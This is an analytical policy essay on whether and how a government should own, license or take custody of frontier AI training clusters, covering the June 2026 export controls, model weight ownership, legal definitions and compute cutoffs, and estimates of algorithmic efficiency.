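AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke forecast in 2024 that the U.S. government would gradually increase its control over AI developers without owning them, a process they called "soft nationalization". They expected the government to care mostly about national security, such as cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China, and much less about ordinary commercial uses. They argued that it could get the control it wanted by combining narrower measures, including resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, approval of large training runs, vetting of customers and seats on company boards. Officials could tighten these one at a time as their concerns grew. Cheng and Katzke thought the government would try full nationalisation only as a last resort, because it would mean a legal and political fight with some of the world's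 most valuable companies and might slow American research.

The objection that nationalisation is difficult has limited force against the cluster proposal, since a few data centres are much easier to buy than Google. The objection that the state can have control without ownership still applies in full. If licences and inspectors can stop the same training runs, buying even a few data centres is an expensive way to stop them.

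The June episode mostly supports them. The government owned none of the machines involved, yet it took two models offline in an evening and then decided who got one of them back. On 26 June a second letter exempted selected "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). When the controls ended four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its new models after only a request. Kalash counts export controls and national-security vetoes as part of a nationalisation that has already begun. That stretches the word, but it shows that these powers depend little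 on ownership.

Defenders of ownership can reply that a company can challenge a regulator's decision in court. In a separate dispute, Anthropic sued in two courts after the Defense Secretary labelled it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that one judge suspended the label with a preliminary injunction, while an appeals court refused to. The underlying case was still going in July. If a judge suspended a stop order for a month, a company could complete a 29-day run and finish the model, even if it later lost the case.

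This reply is weaker where the law requires pre-approval, since the company normally can't start while it litigates. Court challenges also protect companies from bad decisions, and the June order may have been a bad decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order had no interagency review and hadn't needed one. Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that other public models could do the same things. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. A state that owned the cluster could refuse a run on equally thin evidence, and the company would have less to appeal against.

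The risk that industry will capture a licensing agency is a poor reason to prefer ownership, because an owner that hires a contractor also depends on the contractor's expertise. The University of California has held the current Berkeley contract since 2005, and the fee schedule runs to May 2030. Under the contract, the university may propose its own alternatives to the Department's standards and is expected to propose research. That may be good management for a science laboratory, but the state would find it hard to overrule, let alone replace, the operator of a frontier cluster that few outsiders know how to run.

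The best argument for ownership is that the state could refuse a company use of a cluster without showing that the company had broken a rule. A regulator has to apply criteria set by law, and a company that meets them can usually expect a licence. An owner can refuse because it is unsure about a training run or has a better use for the machines. However, strict pre-approval would give a regulator nearly the same power, and public law still binds a government owner, so a company could sue if it believed officials had refused it for political reasons.

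Cheng and Katzke seem right that a government doesn't need ownership to stop a dangerous run. But what happened in June doesn't prove that a licence is enough, because Anthropic chose to obey, and a company with government customers and a public reputation has strong reasons to. Physical control matters if a company might defy an order, or if serious harm could follow within hours. Custody gives the government that control without ownership. Ownership adds the power to direct the research and dispose of the chips, so it is better suited to a government that wants to run its own AI programme than to one that only wants a veto.

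### Who owns the weights

Owning a training cluster doesn't make the state the owner of the model weights produced on it. The company training the model would claim the weights because its staff wrote the code and prepared the data, and the state would claim them because it supplied the machines. Their contract would have to settle who owns the weights before training began.

The national laboratories' contracts are a bad template for frontier clusters. Under Berkeley's, the university is expected to transfer technology to the private sector for the country's benefit. That makes sense for most science, but at a frontier cluster the same clause would encourage the operator to release the technology that the state most needs to protect.

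Copying a model is also easy. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out of the building in about 27 minutes. Partly trained models need protection too, because training software saves copies at intervals. If officials stop the run on day 20 and the company has a copy from day 19, it could finish training in about 10 more days on another cluster of the same size.

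The contract therefore has to cover partial as well as finished weights, and specify where copies may be stored, who may move them and what security the operator must maintain. Belfield refers to a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. No company had reached the third level in 2024, so none could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing a model. Protection against foreign states requires the top of the scale, and Belfield thinks companies may need help from intelligence agencies to get there.

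Strict security conflicts with selling the model. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, through Amazon's cloud platform as well as its own services, and a product that large needs a lot of computing capacity for inference. If the state kept the weights inside the training cluster, the company could serve customers only from there, and the chips would have less time for training. If the state allowed copies elsewhere, it would need licence conditions for every site that held one. The June order avoided this problem by applying to the models wherever they ran. A company that lost access to the cluster could keep its copies unless the contract required it to delete them, and officials would have no certain way to check that it had.

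## Defining the cluster in law

Once a government has chosen between title, licence and custody, its lawyers have to describe the facilities it will take precisely enough for an owner to tell whether the law applies. The United States has one text to start from, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. It asked the Secretary of Commerce to define such clusters. Until she did, section 4.2(b) supplied an interim definition with three conditions:

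- the machines stood together in a single data centre;
- data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) linked them, directly or through other machines;
- their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

The order did not define a data centre, but Executive Order 14141 did in January 2025. Its definition (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025) covers one or more structures at a fixed location, or a dedicated space inside one. A campus of six buildings could count as one data centre, and so could a rented hall. The choice between a whole building and a space inside it matters when tenants share the building. According to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's site data, xAI's cluster of about 11,000 H100s and 1,400 older chips in Atlanta occupies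 only part of its building. A state that took the whole building would also get the other tenants' machines, so an ownership law would do better to name the chips that one operator controls, along with the space, power and cooling they need.

The network condition separates a machine that can train one model from a warehouse of unrelated servers, because chips working on the same model have to exchange partial results constantly. But the order did not specify whether 100 Gbit/s applied to each chip, each server or each link between halls. It also required a speed above 100 Gbit/s, which is itself a standard speed for network equipment. An owner could have put 300,000 H100s in one building, divided them into four groups of 75,000 joined by ordinary 100-gigabit links, and argued that no group reached the cutoff. Whether the divided site could still train one large model depends on the methods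 used for training across several sites. Either way, network speed is a weak basis for deciding who owns a building, because cables are much cheaper to change than chips.

The speed condition is easier to check. "Theoretical maximum" means the chip's advertised speed multiplied by the number of chips, so an inspector needs only an inventory and nobody has to argue about utilisation. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an operation.

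### Number formats

Chips store numbers in formats of different lengths. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit number, but it takes twice as much memory, and a chip can usually do only half as many operations per second on it. Recent Nvidia chips have a feature called sparsity, which doubles the advertised speed by skipping half the multiplications. It works only if enough of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, which is rarely true in training. A speed quoted without sparsity is called dense.

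The order counted any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers or integers of any length. The table shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips, or its newer B200 chips, it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second in each number format. Epoch AI counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s in its site data. The other B200 figures assume that each halving of the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

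| Format | Speed of one H100 (operations/s) | H100s needed | Speed of one B200 (operations/s) | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 9.9 × 10^14 | 101,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 2.0 × 10^15 | 50,000 | 5 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 1 × 10^16 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, dense | no 4-bit mode | – | 1 × 10^16 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | no 4-bit mode | – | 2 × 10^16 | 5,000 |

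The same legal threshold can therefore correspond to H100 clusters that differ fourfold in size and B200 clusters that differ eightfold. The order also did not specify whether a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in a neural network, is one operation or two. Nvidia counts it as two, but an owner who counted it as one could have kept up to 202,000 H100s outside the definition.

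If the law doesn't specify a number format, it can rank clusters in the wrong order. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has a site in Dalton, Georgia, with 12,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which Globaia lists as equal to about 32,000 H100s. The site reaches about a third of the speed in the order's definition at 16 bits, but at least 1.3 times that speed at 4 bits. A cluster of 49,000 H100s would be about 50% faster than the Dalton site at 16 bits, but because the H100 has no 4-bit mode, its best dense speed would fall just below the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. If the law counted each chip's fastest format, the state would take the Dalton site but not the larger H100 cluster.

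CoreWeave could have used the words "for training AI" to argue that 4-bit performance shouldn't count, because developers use 4-bit numbers mainly for inference. But then a building's legal size would depend on current engineering practice. Once someone trained a good model with 4-bit arithmetic, Dalton would cross the cutoff without adding any chips.

The simplest fix is to write "dense 16-bit operations" into the law. Manufacturers could get around that, and would have some reason to, by designing chips that are slow at 16 bits and fast at everything else. A measure that is harder to evade multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, and uses the highest result among all its formats. An H100 scores about 1.6 × 10^16 at either 16 or 8 bits, and a B200 about 4 × 10^16 at 16, 8 or 4. American export controls on chips already use a measure of this kind. On this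 scale the 2023 cutoff, read at 16 bits, becomes 1.6 × 10^21. If the law left the format open, officials would notice the problem when two owners with identical inventories reported totals that differed by a factor of two or four.

### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department fixed some of this in a proposed rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It specified speed "without sparsity", counted a multiplication and addition as two operations, and changed "a capacity of 10^20" to "greater than 10^20". It still gave no number format, so depending on the format, an H100 cluster could reach the cutoff at either 50,000 or 101,000 chips, and a B200 cluster at 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000.

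The proposal raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which also excluded ordinary 200-gigabit networks. It widened the definition in another respect by dropping the requirement of a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them could count as one cluster. SB 1047, a California bill of the same year, also dropped the single-site condition but kept the order's network and speed figures, as the lawyer Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

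Companies above the cutoff, or planning to cross it within six months, would have had to notify the department every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

The rule never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025), and the proposed rulemaking halted the same day (IAPP, *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). Three days later, a new order directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old one that conflicted with the new administration's policy (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal.

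Both texts were written for reporting, where a vague definition does little harm. A company that was unsure whether it had to report could send an email and answer some questions. Under state ownership, the same company would lose a building worth billions, so it would challenge a fourfold ambiguity in court.

### Other measures of size

A law could measure something easier to observe than the number of operations, but different measures select different sites, as two entries in the data republished by Globaia show. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China uses Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to comply with American export controls. CoreWeave's site in Norway uses the much faster B200. The memory figures are based on 96 gigabytes for each H20 and 180 for each B200.

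| | Alibaba Zhangbei | CoreWeave Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 213,211 H20s | 20,096 B200s |
| H100-equivalents | 31,885 | 50,773 |
| Total chip memory | about 20 petabytes | about 4 petabytes |
| Power for computing hardware | 169 MW | 42 MW |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $1.6 billion |

A cutoff of 100 MW or $5 billion would cover the Zhangbei site but not the Norwegian one, even though the Norwegian site has about 60% more computing speed on a quarter of the power. A cutoff of 50,000 H100-equivalents would cover only the Norwegian site, which seems right for a law about training.

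**H100-equivalents** are easy to understand, but the law would need an official table converting every other chip, including the ones Google and Amazon design for themselves. The table would also have to specify a number format, because a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s at 16 or 8 bits but about five in each chip's fastest dense format. Outsiders can get the conversion badly wrong. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data listed Zhangbei at 130,000 H100-equivalents, four times the current figure, presumably because Epoch had assumed faster chips.

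The unit does not determine where the cutoff should be. MIRI's draft agreement sets it at 16 units, a size that MIRI's researchers concede "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

Counting one named chip is simpler still, because officials don't need a conversion table. An American export rule drafted in early 2026 tied its licensing tiers to planned computing capacity, and one threshold was 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*, which Tom's Hardware published when the draft disappeared from the regulatory system. But officials would have to rewrite such a rule for every new generation of chips, and a buyer could avoid it by choosing a different manufacturer.

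**Total chip memory** has the advantage of not depending on the number format. A cluster needs enough memory to hold a large model's weights during training. But memory is just as useful for inference, and it is a poor measure of computing speed. The 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit cutoff have about 8 petabytes of memory. A law with an 8-petabyte cutoff would bring Zhangbei into state ownership, although it has only a third of the computing speed of those H100s.

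**Electrical load** is the easiest measure for an outsider to check, because the power company meters it and satellites can see the cooling equipment. Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up federal permits, covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. If that figure were the ownership test, the Norwegian site would qualify only if the law counted cooling and other overhead. At the site's efficiency, 101,000 H100-equivalents need about 84 MW for the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds 20% to 40% for overhead, which brings the total to between 100 and 117 MW.

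"New load" is a worse problem for an ownership law, because a power test would miss computing capacity added without increasing power use. If Alibaba could buy B200s and replace all its H20s with them, Zhangbei would have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times its present capacity, without drawing an extra megawatt.

Outside estimates of **capital cost** usually track power. Epoch AI's estimates for Zhangbei, Norway, Dalton and the Atlanta cluster all work out at about $38 million per megawatt, so a cutoff in dollars would catch the same sites as a cutoff in megawatts. The owner's invoices would be more informative but easier to manipulate, because one company can own the building, a second the chips and a third the power plant, each below the limit.

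**Rank** means taking the largest five or ten sites, whatever their size. This keeps the number of state-owned facilities fixed and avoids having to update a size threshold. It also makes an owner's rights depend on what competitors build, and the order changes quickly. In one version of Epoch AI's list, Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, was fifth by computing speed. In a newer version, it had dropped out of the top five and Meta's Prometheus had entered in fourth place. The older list also had a Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, in fifth place by power. No American law could transfer that site to the U.S. government, so a national law would need a national ranking. The ranking would also have to be complete, since a single hidden cluster would shift the rank of every smaller one.

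Executive Order 14141 defines a "frontier AI data center" without using a unit of measurement. The term covers any data center that could develop, "within a reasonable time frame", a model that roughly matches the state of the art in performance or in the computing resources behind it. This closely resembles the 1946 clause on fissionable material, which also refers to a reasonable period. The definition is as flexible as that clause, and a company can't evade it by redesigning a chip. It also leaves owners just as unsure whether their data centers qualify, but this mattered little because the order used the definition only to choose federal sites for lease.

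Computing speed adjusted for number length looks like the best test for deciding which clusters to transfer to the state, because it is closest to what makes a cluster dangerous and an owner can calculate it. Electrical load is better suited to finding undeclared sites. A law could require every data centre drawing more than, say, 50 MW to file an inventory of its chips, and then apply the ownership cutoff to the inventories. A 50 MW threshold is low enough to allow for chips more efficient than the B200. Zhangbei would have to file an inventory, but the state would not take over its building.

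### How many sites each cutoff would catch

A count of the sites operating on 10 June 2026 in Epoch AI's data gives the following totals, with Zhangbei at its corrected size.

| Cutoff (H100-equivalents) | Matching reading of the 2023 definition | Sites caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 8-bit with sparsity | 39 |
| 50,000 | 8-bit, dense | 33 |
| 101,000 | 16-bit, dense | 24 |
| 250,000 | – | 9 |
| 500,000 | – | 4 |

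The unspecified number format would thus determine whether the definition covers 15 sites. Of the 24 sites it covers at 16 bits, 23 are in the United States and the other is DayOne Nusajaya. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own 18 of the 24, and Google owns seven of those.

These totals could be too high or too low. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and stand within about 10 kilometres of each other, even if no network connects them, so some of the 24 may be several smaller clusters in law. The list is also incomplete. Its first version covered 13 large American sites, which together held only about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It has since grown to 99 sites, so a count today would be higher than the one for June. The list also does not distinguish training from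 inference, and which of the two should make a site subject to state ownership is a separate question.

A cutoff in megawatts could produce a similarly short list. In the version of the list with Nusajaya in fifth place, four sites had more than 500 MW for computing hardware: Amazon's New Carlisle in Indiana with 1,037, Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946, Abilene with 824 and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with 636. Nusajaya had 473. But Epoch AI says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Fairwater Atlanta could be at 455 MW and Nusajaya at 660, which would put Nusajaya above the cutoff and Fairwater Atlanta below it. Inspectors could use satellite estimates to decide where to look, but title to a building would have to depend on the owner's meters and purchase records.

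The 2023 cutoff no longer picks out only the largest clusters. The first site in the data to reach about 100,000 H100-equivalents was xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024, the same month as the Commerce Department's proposal. That capacity was almost exactly the cutoff at 16-bit precision and double the cutoff at 8-bit. So in its first year the definition described a machine at or beyond the frontier, as a law on only the largest clusters should. By June 2026, 24 sites were above the cutoff, and the largest had more than seven times the required capacity.

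Colossus 2 shows how far the frontier has moved since. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI still listed it at 946 MW, which corresponds to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 11 times the 16-bit cutoff. The newer version of the list puts it at 1,246 MW and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, compared with 29 days for a cluster at the cutoff. A government that had adopted the 2023 cutoff for state ownership would now have to buy two dozen sites, many of them far below the frontier. To own only a handful, it would need a cutoff of around 500,000 H100-equivalents and would have to keep raising it.

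### Why a training threshold cannot do this job

The best-known thresholds in AI law measure the computation used to train a model rather than the size of a cluster. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets the figure at 10^26, including later fine-tuning, according to a comment under MIRI's explanation of its own compute limits. Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26 for models, alongside its definition of a cluster. These thresholds determine which developers must test a model, report on it or publish information about it.

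Training-compute thresholds do not identify a particular building. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days on 101,000 H100s, a month on 10,000 and almost ten months on 1,000. All 39 sites in the table could do it, as could many that Epoch AI does not track. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP excludes fewer sites than it seems to, because a cluster of 25,000 H100s could reach it in under four months. A rule based on training would also give the state no claim to a site with a million H100-equivalents that had only been used to answer customers' questions, even though its owner could start a frontier training run there the next day.

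A developer can also train a model in one building and refine it in another. The EU places its obligations on the model's developer wherever the work took place, as a rule about testing needs to. A state ownership rule would have to take one building or both, and the model's total FLOP count provides no basis for choosing between them.

Rules based on training compute and rules based on cluster size also have different gaps. Harned describes how a company could train a large model that it never sells in Europe, use it to teach a smaller one, and sell the smaller one after training it with less than 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also combine several models, each below the threshold, into a system that performs better than any one of them. A cluster rule would still apply to the data centre where the large model was trained, because neither method makes it smaller. But it would miss a developer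 who doesn't need a large data centre because the small models are already good enough.

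## Keeping the size cutoff current as methods improve

A size cutoff goes out of date in two ways. Companies build bigger clusters, which is why 24 sites had passed the 2023 definition by June 2026. Researchers also find ways to train equally good models with less compute, so a small cluster can eventually do what once took a large one. Algorithmic efficiency is the measure of this second change, and it describes how little compute a given capability takes. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, and a capability takes C0 FLOP today, then after t years it takes

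C(t) = C0 ÷ g^t

The compute needed halves about every seven and a half months if g = 3, and every three months if g = 16. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60, partly because they measure different things.

### Estimating the rate

The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. They then fitted a formula in which errors shrink with model size, training data and time, and attributed the effect of time to better methods. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which most people round to three. The estimate covers only pre-training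 and stops in 2023, so it is best read as a historical rate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and k for how much extra compute helps. To find k, they needed models of several sizes built in the same way, and they had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

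The result depends heavily on the choice of model family. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The central figure rises to about 9 if one follows the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. For each score on a general index of AI ability, it fits a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with the least training compute to date. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and by a weighted average of about 60. As a check, the paper compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the compute, which implies a factor of roughly 40 a year.

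Some of those lines are based on very few models, and one implies a gain of 30,000 times a year. A critic in the comments blamed two wastefully trained models for the high average. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up. The author's forecast for the following year was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

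Catch-up matters more for a cutoff, because the government wants to know when a smaller cluster will be able to repeat what a large one has done. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

### Three years from 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which 100,000 H100s can do in 29 days. The table shows how much compute the same capability would take in three years, and how many H100s it would then need to reach it in 29 days.

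| Gain per year | What the estimate measures | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 4 × 10^24 | 3,700 |
| 6 times | Capability at the frontier | 5 × 10^23 | 460 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 × 10^23 | 100 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 2 × 10^22 | 24 |

A developer willing to train for 290 days would need only a tenth as many chips. If training methods became 16 times more efficient each year, the capability would then nearly fit under the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft agreement, a limit that looks extreme today. If they became 60 times more efficient each year, it would take less than one chip.

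One good reason not to extend the higher rates that far is that part of catch-up is copying. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. A developer has to query the larger model to distil it, so catch-up would probably slow if a state owned the frontier clusters and kept their models away from the public. The state would not get this benefit if it let companies sell access to those models, as they do now.

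The gains may also be smaller on small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain it measured at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the run, from 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI's account of the experiments. If most improvements behave like this, dividing 10^26 by the same factor every year overstates what a few dozen chips can do. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so they provide little direct evidence about runs a million times larger. They also suggest that progress comes in occasional jumps, which a smooth formula doesn't capture, so a cutoff could look safe for years and then become useless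 in a few months.

Benchmarks probably exaggerate the rate too, because developers train their models to do well on them. Recent reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so counting only their training compute understates how much they need. Epoch AI's figure of 10 seems a sensible planning assumption, with 16 as a stress test.

### Too many sites and too few

Suppose the law fixes the cutoff at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest clusters keep growing 2.7-fold a year, as the leading private systems did up to 2025. After three years, a cluster at the cutoff that was once the largest in the world would have a twentieth of the leader's capacity, but the state would still have to buy it. If training methods also became 6 times more efficient each year, someone with the equivalent of 460 H100s could by then reach the capability that originally worried Congress, and the law would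 not apply to them.

Raising the cutoff corrects the first error but makes the second worse. On these figures, the ratio between the largest cluster and the smallest one that can reach the original capability grows about 16-fold a year, so no single cutoff stays right for long.

If the cutoff were too low, the error would be easy to see, because the list of state-owned sites would fill up with clusters that nobody considers frontier. If it were too high, the error would show when a developer below the cutoff produced a model as capable as one from a state cluster a year or two earlier, and by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

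*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone can get better performance for the same money. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches capability X first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has moved well beyond it.

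This model of how capabilities spread includes no measured rates, but it clarifies the choice facing a government. A state that owns the largest clusters benefits from the performance effect. It could, for instance, use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. Ownership does not limit the access effect. In biology, where an attack may be much easier than a defence, a head start could be worth little. The advantage also shrinks where better performance stops being useful. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a giant cluster offers no useful improvement on that task.

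### How long the lead lasts

The formula gives a rough estimate of the head start. If a private cluster is R times smaller than the state's, it needs

t = ln R ÷ ln g

years to repeat the state's training run in the same running time. A cluster a tenth of the size would need about 25 months at a gain of 3 times a year, 15 months at 6 and 10 months at 16. This assumes that private developers learn the new methods as soon as the state does. Secrecy would make the wait longer.

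A rival that can download an equally good model doesn't have to train one. The delay between a closed model and the first open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to match it is therefore a more direct measure of how long exclusivity lasts. It reflects the combined effect of better methods, distillation and the growth of rivals' clusters. The delay can be short. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training compute, which Epoch AI thinks would be easier to explain if a lot of distillation was involved.

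One case isn't enough to predict the delay, which depends on whether capable developers keep publishing weights. But a government should plan for whichever comes first, the date from the formula or the release of an open model, because it could have only a few months to prepare its defences instead of the 25 it expected.

### Ways to move the line

The obvious ways to update the cutoff would affect private owners very differently. For example, a company might own 50,000 H100s, half the original cutoff of 100,000, and have built its site believing the state would leave it alone.

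**A scheduled reduction** lowers the cutoff by a formula written into the law. If the cutoff falls to a third of its level every year, it drops below the size of the company's cluster in less than eight months. The company and its lenders would know the date in advance, but the company would lose the site early in the chips' working life. Other companies would probably build smaller clusters, build abroad or demand a high price for selling. After three years the cutoff would be 3,700 H100s, low enough to reach start-ups and well-funded universities. Yet if the true efficiency gain were 16-fold a year, even that cutoff would be about 150 times too high.

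A schedule also makes sense only if the law should always cover the same capability. Heim (2024) disputes that it should in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, arguing that efficiency gains set only the fastest pace at which a threshold might need to fall. If society learns to cope with models of a certain ability, or experiments show they are less risky than people feared, the threshold can stay where it is or rise. Heim was writing about thresholds for models, but his argument is stronger for state ownership, because each unnecessary reduction would require the state to buy more clusters.

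**A relative cutoff** might cover any cluster with at least a fifth of the capacity of the largest. The cutoff then rises as the largest cluster grows, so the company with 50,000 H100s stays below it unless it expands quickly, and the state's list stays short. When the estimate for Colossus 2 went from about 1.1 million to nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, this cutoff would have risen from 220,000 to 300,000. Any site between those figures would have dropped out of state ownership, at least on paper, and its former owner might have asked for it back.

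If the state owned all the largest clusters, a relative cutoff would also let it hold private companies back by not expanding, since its own building programme would set the limit for everyone else. The bigger weakness is that a relative cutoff ignores the access effect. The state stays at the frontier, but dangerous capabilities that required the largest clusters a year earlier become achievable on clusters below the cutoff.

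**Agency revision** lets officials set the cutoff, as the 1946 Act did. The EU's AI Act already requires the European Commission to amend its threshold for models when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim thinks hardware efficiency is the wrong reason, because a cheaper chip changes what a run costs and not what a given number of operations can achieve. He prefers regular agency reviews to a threshold in "effective compute", which multiplies actual compute by the efficiency gained since a reference model. To measure effective compute, officials would have to choose a performance test, could apply it only after training, and might need the developer's trade secrets. The measure works even less well for clusters, because two identical buildings would have different legal sizes if one owner had better methods.

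The company with 50,000 H100s would have the least certainty under this approach. It could lose its site after any review, so it would have a strong reason to lobby the agency. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting how far and how often the cutoff may change, and by requiring a year's notice.

**A capability trigger** would transfer a cluster when a model trained there passed a test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Size would no longer matter, so the company could lose its site at any time, and it would have a motive to test its models badly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes limiting capabilities directly as ideal, but rejects it because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. The trigger would therefore come too late, since the weights may be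 elsewhere by then. Heim proposes using compute as a first filter and capability tests as the second step. That works well for a licence, where a worrying result can lead to stricter conditions, but it is a poor basis for taking ownership of a cluster.

Lawmakers will be tempted to exempt existing sites from any reduction in the cutoff, but an exemption would have to come with a licence, and perhaps a ban on adding chips, because an old cluster becomes more capable as methods improve. At a gain of 6 times a year, the company's 50,000 H100s could do in 10 days next year what takes them 58 days now. The closest precedent is in MIRI's draft, which would let people keep using models made before the agreement, including ones above its limit of 10^24 FLOP. Unlike clusters, though, old models mostly stay as capable as they were unless they are trained further.

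Delay has a similar effect. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect after one or two years, and allowed for this when it chose a low limit. If training efficiency improves 3-fold each year, then after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. If it improves 16-fold each year, the same run would match one of about 2.6 × 10^26 today, which is above every threshold now in American law.

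Two separate cutoffs would probably work best. A relative cutoff, which an agency would adjust within limits set by Congress, would determine which few clusters the state owns. A much lower cutoff, which falls as methods improve, would determine who needs a licence or has to report. The company with 50,000 H100s would keep its building but have to accept inspectors.

### Barnett's case that the line eventually fails

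In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) doubts that any compute threshold can last if progress continues. He asks whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development if they later wanted to, and lists better algorithms among the changes that are almost impossible to reverse. As methods improve, governments first have to lower the limit for the large clusters they monitor, and then small, unmonitored clusters become sufficient to train dangerous models. He argues that control through compute would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

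By the decay formula, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only one in about ten years if efficiency grows 3 times a year, six years if it grows 6 times and four years if it grows 16 times. Those dates assume the formula holds over a hundred-thousandfold reduction. If gains are smaller at small scale, it may take far longer or never happen. Barnett works at MIRI, which also produced the highest estimate in his range of 3 to 60. But even at the lowest rate, a fixed cutoff becomes obsolete within a few years.

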